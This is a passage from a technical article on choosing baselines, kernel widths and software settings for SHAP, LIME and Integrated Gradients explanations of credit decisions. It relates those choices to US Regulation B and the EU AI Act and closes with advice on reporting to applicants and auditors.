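They began with a one-feature model, a polynomial fitted to points from the curve $x\sin x + 10$, and ran LIME at many kernel widths. They measured the surrogate's fit by $R^2$ and its stability by the CSI, their index of overlapping confidence intervals. As the kernel widened, the fit got worse and the stability improved. This is expected, since a straight line can fit a short piece of a curve closely, but its slope changes easily when the samples are close together.

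OptiLIME asks the user for a level of fit, such as 0.9, and looks for the widest kernel that reaches it. The search maximizes

$$l(\nu) = \begin{cases} R^2(\nu) & \text{if } R^2(\nu) \le 0.9 \\ 1.8 - R^2(\nu) & \text{if } R^2(\nu) > 0.9 \end{cases}$$

which peaks where the fit is exactly 0.9. Because each run of LIME gives a slightly different $R^2$, the program uses Bayesian optimization, a search method designed for noisy functions.

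The resulting kernel width gives the largest neighbourhood in which a linear description of the model is about 90% accurate. That is a much better reason for choosing a width than there is for the library's default, $0.75\sqrt{d}$. Stadler and colleagues can only suggest that the default worked well in the developers' own experiments.

A small example shows how the criterion behaves. Suppose the model's output is $x^2$ and the weighted samples follow a normal distribution around the applicant's value $x$, with standard deviation $s$. The best straight line then has a fit of

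$$R^2 = \frac{2x^2}{2x^2 + s^2}$$

so a fit of 0.9 requires $s = 0.47\,|x|$. An applicant at 1 gets a neighbourhood ten times as wide as an applicant at 0.1. At 0, where the curve turns, $R^2$ is zero for every width, and OptiLIME has nothing to find. The surrogate's slope of zero is correct there, so a poor fit doesn't always mean a misleading score.

Different people therefore get different kernel widths, which makes their explanations harder to compare. Visani and colleagues explained a model of death risk trained on health records from 14,407 people. One more year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old and by 0.79 points for a 49-year-old. They read this as a difference in how age affects the two people, but part of it could come from the narrower kernel used for the 49-year-old.

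The choice of 0.9 also needs justification. Visani and colleagues call it a reasonable level and advise users who want more stability to accept a lower one. That advice conflates two problems, because a wider kernel changes the quantity being estimated, whereas most of the instability at narrow widths is estimation error, which more or better-placed samples would reduce. A user who widens the kernel to get steadier scores is letting the available computing determine what the scores measure. OptiLIME's search already takes 123 and 147 seconds on a laptop for the two people, but using more computing to draw extra samples would be better than estimating a less local quantity.

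Measuring the fit is also a good way to catch bad bins. For a linear model with one feature spread evenly from −10 to 10 and equally weighted samples, the surrogate fits perfectly without bins. With four bins, it explains only about 6% of the variation for an applicant in the third bin, and with five bins, it explains none for an applicant in the middle bin. Stadler and colleagues don't use bins because they think binning loses information and doesn't generally make the results easier to understand.

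Visani and colleagues also recommend dropping the ridge penalty, because LIME's samples come directly from the model and contain no random noise for the penalty to suppress.

### One reference or several

Many references pass these tests for SHAP and IG, so some researchers look for one neutral reference that suits every case. Users then don't have to think of a contrast, and a lender can't choose one that makes it look good. This approach works best when the user wants to know why a prediction is unusual.

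But references with neutral predictions can still give different scores. In Hentschel's two-feature example, an artificial input with a neutral prediction gave average scores of 1.68 and −1.62 over a million inputs, while about 100 real rows with neutral predictions gave 0.62 and −0.56. Hentschel prefers the real rows because the artificial input lies far from most of the data. That is a sensible reason, but it adds a criterion beyond neutrality. Martino and Tschiatschek define neutral as equal probabilities for every class, but accept that other references, such as one with a tie between two chosen classes, may suit other purposes. For a lender, such a tie would suit a question about the line between acceptance and refusal, so the choice of reference again depends on the purpose.

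Averaging over many baselines avoids the blind spots of any single one. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* raises the concern that this only postpones the problem, since the user now has to choose a distribution. It does, but a distribution can be easier to defend, because "accepted applicants" describes a real group and a single baseline often matches no real person. Averaging goes wrong when it combines answers to different questions. For the lender who adds income to savings, the scores are (+1, −2) against the average applicant and (−2, −1) against the average approved one. Their mean, (−0.5, −1.5), is a comparison with someone halfway between the two, which answers neither question.

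Attributions against different references answer different questions, so reporting them side by side shows differences that an average can hide. Merrick and Taly explain a prediction for a well-educated person with a low predicted chance of high earnings. Education scored −0.01 on average, which makes it look irrelevant. After they grouped the background by the scores it produced, education scored +0.08 against 28% of the background, −0.15 against another 10%, and −0.47 against 2%.

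When explanations for different settings are reported side by side, their number grows quickly. Three references, three kernel widths and two sets of bins make 18 explanations, and a reader will probably choose the one they like. It works better to report two or three comparisons that someone might want and note which conclusions hold in all of them.

### A worked choice for a refused applicant

Merrick and Taly's example of a refused borrower is convenient because the model has only five features and they published the scores. Suppose the borrower asks why they were refused when others were accepted. The model consists of decision trees, so IG can't be used, and SHAP suits the question better than LIME because the borrower is asking for a comparison with a group of people. In the table, "computed" means a calculation can show the choice is good enough, "argued" means the choice depends on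 reasons someone could dispute, and "conventional" means another choice would have been just as good.

| Setting | Choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Accepted applicants | Argued |
| Part of that group | Everyone, with a second run on those near the cutoff | Argued |
| Filling in absent features | Whole rows, ignoring the values present | Argued |
| Number of background rows | Every accepted applicant on record | Computed |
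| Coalitions | All 32 | Computed |
| Random seed | None needed | Computed |
| Scale of the output | Predicted risk | Conventional |
| Rounding | Two decimals | Conventional |

The borrower's question determines the comparison group, unless the law requires a different one. The second run is included because the borrower didn't specify which accepted applicants to use.

Marginal filling creates unrealistic combinations of features, but it is the right choice if the borrower wants to know which entries in the application produced the refusal. An auditor looking for proxies for a protected characteristic has reason to choose conditional filling instead.

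With 10,000 accepted applicants, the 32 coalitions take about 310,000 model evaluations, which is manageable for decision trees. The result has no sampling error relative to the lender's own records. A lender with a slower model could use fewer rows and check the confidence intervals.

Predicted risk is easier to read than log odds, the scale that Sudjianto and Burakov used. The scale affects the target quantity, because scores in log odds aren't simply rescaled risk scores. The lender should therefore state which scale it used.

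With these settings, recent accounts score 0.11, address 0.04, debt ratio 0.03, and credit score and income 0.02 each. The published intervals are narrow enough to separate address from debt ratio if the gap is really about 0.01. They can't separate credit score from income after rounding, so a letter should present them as equal.

Recent accounts and address also rank first and second when the reference is all applicants, so those two reasons hold whichever of the two groups the lender uses. The other three appear only in the comparison with accepted applicants, and the lender should say so in the letter. Merrick and Taly didn't publish scores for people near the cutoff, so the lender would need to compare the applicant with that group before treating even the top reason as settled.

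If the model were a neural network, the lender could keep the same comparison group by averaging IG over accepted applicants, and could check the step count against a longer run. With LIME, more of the choices would be hard to defend. The lender could switch off the bins because of how they behave on linear models, drop the ridge penalty, and compute how many samples it needs. It could then choose a kernel width that meets a target for local fit, but it could not calculate whether 0.9 is a better target than 0.8, so it should try both and see whether any of the reasons in the letter change.

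## Software defaults, legal rules and what to report

A lender that never thinks about these settings still gets an explanation, because the software supplies most of them. SHAP and LIME are Python libraries for the methods of the same names. Captum is a library for explaining neural networks, and its developers list its IG settings in Captum's *Integrated Gradients*. Clarify is the explanation tool in Amazon's SageMaker cloud service, and Amazon discusses its reference in AWS's *SHAP Baselines for Explainability*. The defaults are:

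| Software | Reference or neighbourhood | Budget | Other defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, KernelSHAP | The user must supply background rows | 2,048 coalitions plus two per feature | At most ten features get a nonzero score |
| SHAP, TreeSHAP | Background rows if the user supplies them, otherwise training counts stored in the trees | No sampling of coalitions | Scores in the model's raw output, such as log odds |
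| LIME, tables | Four quantile bins, kernel width $0.75\sqrt{d}$ | 5,000 samples | Ten features, no fixed seed |
| LIME, images | Kernel width 0.25 | 1,000 samples | No fixed seed |
| Captum, IG | All zeros | 50 steps | No completeness check unless the user asks |
| AWS, Clarify | Cluster centres from the input data | Optional setting | Optional seed |

### What the defaults do

KernelSHAP's default budget covers every coalition when there are 11 features or fewer (11 features make 2,048 coalitions). The data for the refused applicant with two disjoint lists has 16 features, so the default budget would cover 2,080 of 65,536 coalitions, or about 3%.

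Since version 0.47, KernelSHAP has also kept only ten features by default. The old default dropped features only when the program evaluated less than 20% of the coalitions, so a bigger budget removed the limit. The new limit applies at any budget, so it is part of the target quantity. Suppose a model adds up 12 features, each of which raises an applicant's risk by 0.01 compared with the background. Each feature's Shapley value is 0.01. With a limit of ten, two features get zero and the other ten get 0.012 each, because the scores must still add up to 0.12. Mei and Lin warn bank analysts about this because feature selection can make a regression more stable while moving its scores away from the Shapley values.

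The SHAP developers suggest using the whole training set as the background for small problems, and a single reference value or k-means centres for larger ones. The latter two options save time but change what the prediction is compared with, and Hwang and colleagues found that k-means centres often change the top three features.

In an example from InterpretML's *Shapley Additive Explanations*, 455 rows are enough for the library to warn about slow run times and suggest reducing the background with a random sample or k-means. The warning concerns only speed. An R version of the method, *kernelshap*, uses 200 background rows by default and calculates exact scores for up to eight features. Two analysts could therefore both write "KernelSHAP with default settings" and mean different calculations.

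TreeSHAP's default is the easiest to miss. If the user supplies background rows, the program uses marginal filling. If not, it follows the applicant's values down each tree and, at any split on an absent feature, averages the branches, weighted by how many training examples went each way.

Merrick and Taly's hiring rule, which accepts only men who are good lifters, shows how much this can matter. Their population is 90% men, and every good lifter in it is a man. A tree could check sex first or lifting first and make exactly the same decisions. For a man who lifts well, the scores are:

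| How TreeSHAP fills in absent features | Male | Good lifter |
|---|---|---|
| Background rows, either tree | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| Training counts, tree that checks sex first | 0.078 | 0.422 |
| Training counts, tree that checks lifting first | 0 | 0.500 |

In the first tree, a good lifter of unknown sex has a 90% chance of going down the men's branch, so the program values that coalition at 0.9. In the second tree, the program reaches the question about sex after narrowing the population to good lifters, who are all men, so the coalition is worth 1 and being male adds nothing. An auditor could miss sex discrimination in the second tree because nobody supplied a background.

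The choice also restricts the output scale, because SHAP can give scores in predicted probability only with marginal filling. A lender that wants to explain an XGBoost model in probabilities therefore needs a background dataset.

Even with binning switched off, LIME by default centres its samples on the average of the data, and the user has to set a separate option to centre them on the applicant. For images, LIME draws a random seed for the segmentation unless the user fixes one, so the superpixels can differ between runs, which makes their scores hard to compare.

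Captum's zero baseline is black if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the average colour if the program has subtracted the average from them. Changing the preprocessing can therefore change the scores even if Captum's settings stay the same. Sarpong and Commey consider the zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images, but that seems too strong when zero is the average colour.

Captum's 50 steps are fewer than the averages of 92 to 269 that Sotoudeh and Thakur needed for an error below 5%. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because Captum uses Gauss–Legendre integration, which spaces its steps unevenly and is more efficient for smooth functions. The completeness gap gives a first indication of whether 50 steps are enough, but Captum returns it only on request.

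Amazon is the most direct about the baseline, telling users that the choice is "crucial" and that different baselines will give different explanations for the same prediction. But if the user doesn't choose one, Clarify computes it from clusters. Amazon suggests using either an average person or a baseline that suits the question, such as people from a similar demographic background. It adds that giving the baseline the applicant's own demographic attributes lets the user focus on other features. Like the same-age baseline discussed earlier, such a baseline suits advice but not a fairness audit.

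### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law also leaves the choice of reference partly open. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The official commentary describes two ways to choose those reasons when the lender uses a credit score. In the first, the lender picks the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. The second uses the average for all applicants instead. A lender may use another method if it gives results substantially similar to either.

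A traditional scorecard gives an applicant $s_i(x_i)$ points for each factor and adds them up. The commentary's shortfalls are then SHAP scores with the sign reversed:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Z \in G}\big[s_i(Z_i)\big] - s_i(x_i) = -\phi_i$$

Here $G$ is the comparison group, which serves as the background. The commentary thus accepts two different references for the same refusal.

They can lead to different letters. Suppose the lender who adds income to savings sets a passing score of 9, and people who just passed average 6.5 for income and 2.5 for savings. The refused applicant has an income of 5 and savings of 3.

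| Comparison group | Income | Savings | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants (4, 5) | +1 | −2 | Savings |
| Those who just passed (6.5, 2.5) | −1.5 | +0.5 | Income |

The lender could name savings or income as the main reason and follow the commentary either way.

The commentary has no instructions for extending the comparison to a model with interactions, which has no fixed number of points for each factor. SHAP with either group as its background is the obvious extension, but the lender would have to defend it. Even "people who just passed" leaves room for choice, as Sudjianto and Burakov's two samples from that group showed. All accepted applicants were a suitable background for the question Merrick and Taly's borrower had, but they are not one of the two named groups. A US lender that used them should check that the reasons are much the same with one of the named groups as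 the background.

The commentary also limits how a lender can fill in absent features, because the stated reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. A letter based on conditional filling could break this rule by naming a feature that the model never uses.

The commentary to Regulation B forbids a lender from leaving out a factor that was a principal reason for its decision, although the regulation doesn't require an explanation program to return the same reasons twice. If two runs estimate the same quantity but their top-three lists have nothing in common, a letter based on at least one of them has probably left out a principal reason. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but it warns that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant, so a lender with six nearly equal reasons can't solve the problem just by listing them all.

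The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, issued guidance in 2022 on refusals based on complex algorithms. The CFPB noted that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy. In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents from across consumer finance. In November 2025 it proposed changes to other parts of Regulation B, including the rules on disparate impact and on discouraging applicants. Neither step removed the duty to give reasons, which comes from the statute, or the two comparison groups, which come from the commentary, so lenders are as free to choose as before.

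### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems, which include systems for assessing a person's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

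The article doesn't mention feature scores, comparison groups or repeatability. A lender could try to comply by giving an attribution, describing its policy in words or explaining what would have led to a different result. Someone who received different reasons from two runs could reasonably argue that neither explanation was meaningful, but they would be relying on the article's general wording, not a specific requirement.

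As adopted in 2024, the Act made this right apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules, but it covers only systems classified as high-risk under them. It is therefore less clear than the original text suggests when the right will take effect in practice, and a lender should check the amended timetable.

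### A checklist and a filled-in report

Neither set of rules specifies which settings a lender should record. Sarpong and Commey propose a list of ten items for studies that use attributions. They consider dependence on the baseline a failure only when researchers don't report the baseline, or when they present an explanation as the only correct one even though it depends on a setting.

The table applies their ten items to the refused applicant from the German credit data, using the details that Hwang and colleagues published.

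| Item | Entry for the refused applicant |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Transformer for tables; 94% probability of being a bad credit risk |
| Features and display | 16 application fields, ranked by absolute score |
| Reference | 100 of the 790 training rows, drawn at random for each run |
| Absent features | Filled from whole rows, ignoring the values present |
| Coalitions | KernelSHAP with up to 1,024 of 65,536 |
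| Mathematical properties | Scores add up to the prediction minus that run's background average |
| Approximation | Five runs, with background seeds 0, 42, 84, 126 and 168; no control over the coalition draws |
| Sanity checks | None reported |
| Faithfulness and stability | No faithfulness test; no feature in the top three in more than three runs |
| Known problems | Some filled-in applicants may be unrealistic; the top three are unreliable |

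The sanity checks in the eighth row test whether an explanation depends on what the model learned. One check scrambles the model's weights, and the other retrains the model on shuffled labels. If the attribution scores hardly change, they can't be explaining the model.

The checklist is a good start, but Sarpong and Commey's credit example shows that a completed form can still mislead. They describe a TreeSHAP explanation with 1,000 reference rows as having "no sampling error". That is true for those 1,000 rows, but if they are a random sample of a larger training set, some sampling error remains. With a standard deviation of 0.2 across single-row scores, each score would have a standard error of 0.006. If the errors were independent, the lender couldn't confidently order two features whose scores differed by less than about 0.018. The example also omits a stability measure, although the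 checklist's ninth item includes one.

The list would be more useful for a single decision if the lender also explained why it chose the reference, showed which conclusions still hold with a second plausible reference, and recorded the software version. The version matters because an update such as SHAP 0.47 can change the scores even when the lender's code stays the same.

### Reporting several runs

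Hwang and colleagues argue against reporting a single SHAP run as if it were the only explanation. They want users to repeat the whole process, summarize how the rankings vary, and compare the variation with a random model. Part of their proposal involves retraining the model, which is useful for research but less so for a refusal letter. The applicant wants to know about the model used to refuse them, so the lender should keep that model and repeat only the explanation.

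As a simple summary, they define a "stable core" of features that reach the top three in at least four of five runs. The refused applicant's core is empty, while the median applicant in the same data has three features in it. Hwang and colleagues call the rule illustrative, and five runs do make it rather coarse. If the runs are independent, a feature that reaches the top three 60% of the time will still pass in 34% of such reports:

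$$5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 = 0.34$$

With 20 runs and the same 80% threshold, it would pass in only about 5%.

Their example report gives the median score of each feature, but the mean is a better estimate of the score against all the training data. For existing credits, which had one very high score, the median is 0.004, while the mean must lie between 0.020 and 0.036. A reader who sees only the median would miss that a few background rows may matter a great deal. Mean scores also add up correctly, which medians generally don't. A report could give the mean, the range and the number of runs in which each feature reached the top three.

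Five runs take five times the computation. Hwang and colleagues needed 24 hours for 9,000 credit predictions, or 9.6 seconds each. Five runs would take 48 seconds for one applicant and five days for all 9,000. The extra runs serve as a check, and averaging five independent runs also cuts the standard error to less than half that of a single run.

For one disputed refusal, the lender can calculate an exact answer, relative to the training data, by evaluating all 65,536 coalitions against all 790 training rows. This takes about 52 million model evaluations, or about 80 minutes on one graphics processor at the speed implied by the 24-hour figure. The refused applicant could then get one exact list instead of two contradictory ones. Doing the same for all 198 people in the test data would take about 11 days, so it makes sense to start with a few short runs and save the full calculation for people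 whose reasons keep changing.

### What to tell the applicant and the auditor

An applicant needs to know whom the lender compared them with, which reasons persist when the baseline, seed or settings change, and which they could act on. They have little use for a kernel width or a list of seeds. For Merrick and Taly's borrower, a letter could read: "We compared your application with those of all applicants. The number of accounts you opened recently raised your estimated risk the most, followed by your address." If the lender had tried both comparison groups, it could add that these two reasons also ranked highest in a comparison with accepted applicants.

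The letter shouldn't suggest that a score predicts the effect of a change, which Sarpong and Commey list as a common misreading of attributions. A score of 0.11 for recent accounts describes a difference from a group, and doesn't mean that closing one account would lower the risk by 0.11. To tell applicants what would get them accepted, the lender needs to rerun the model with changed inputs.

To be honest with the applicant in the German credit data, the lender should wait for the full calculation before writing the letter. If several reasons still came out nearly equal, the lender could say so instead of ranking them. "Your savings, checking account and credit history contributed about equally" would be more useful than a ranking that another run might reverse.

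To repeat the calculation and try a different one, an auditor needs the exact model and background rows, the rule for absent features and the code. Mei and Lin recommend that banks also keep the sampled coalitions and the details of the fitted regression. A saved seed isn't always a substitute for the coalitions. Hwang and colleagues' coalition seed, for example, had no effect. Supplying a seed is also optional in AWS Clarify. Regulation B requires lenders to keep records of consumer credit applications for 25 months after notifying the applicant, which would be a sensible minimum for these records too.

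Whoever picks the background can influence the result, so the lender should disclose the choice to the applicant and the auditor. The auditor should rerun the attribution with other background groups. For example, if the lender's reference has the same age as the applicant, the auditor can substitute people of all ages and check whether age then contributes to the result. The auditor should also draw fresh samples, because reusing the lender's rows and coalitions will reproduce any sampling error.
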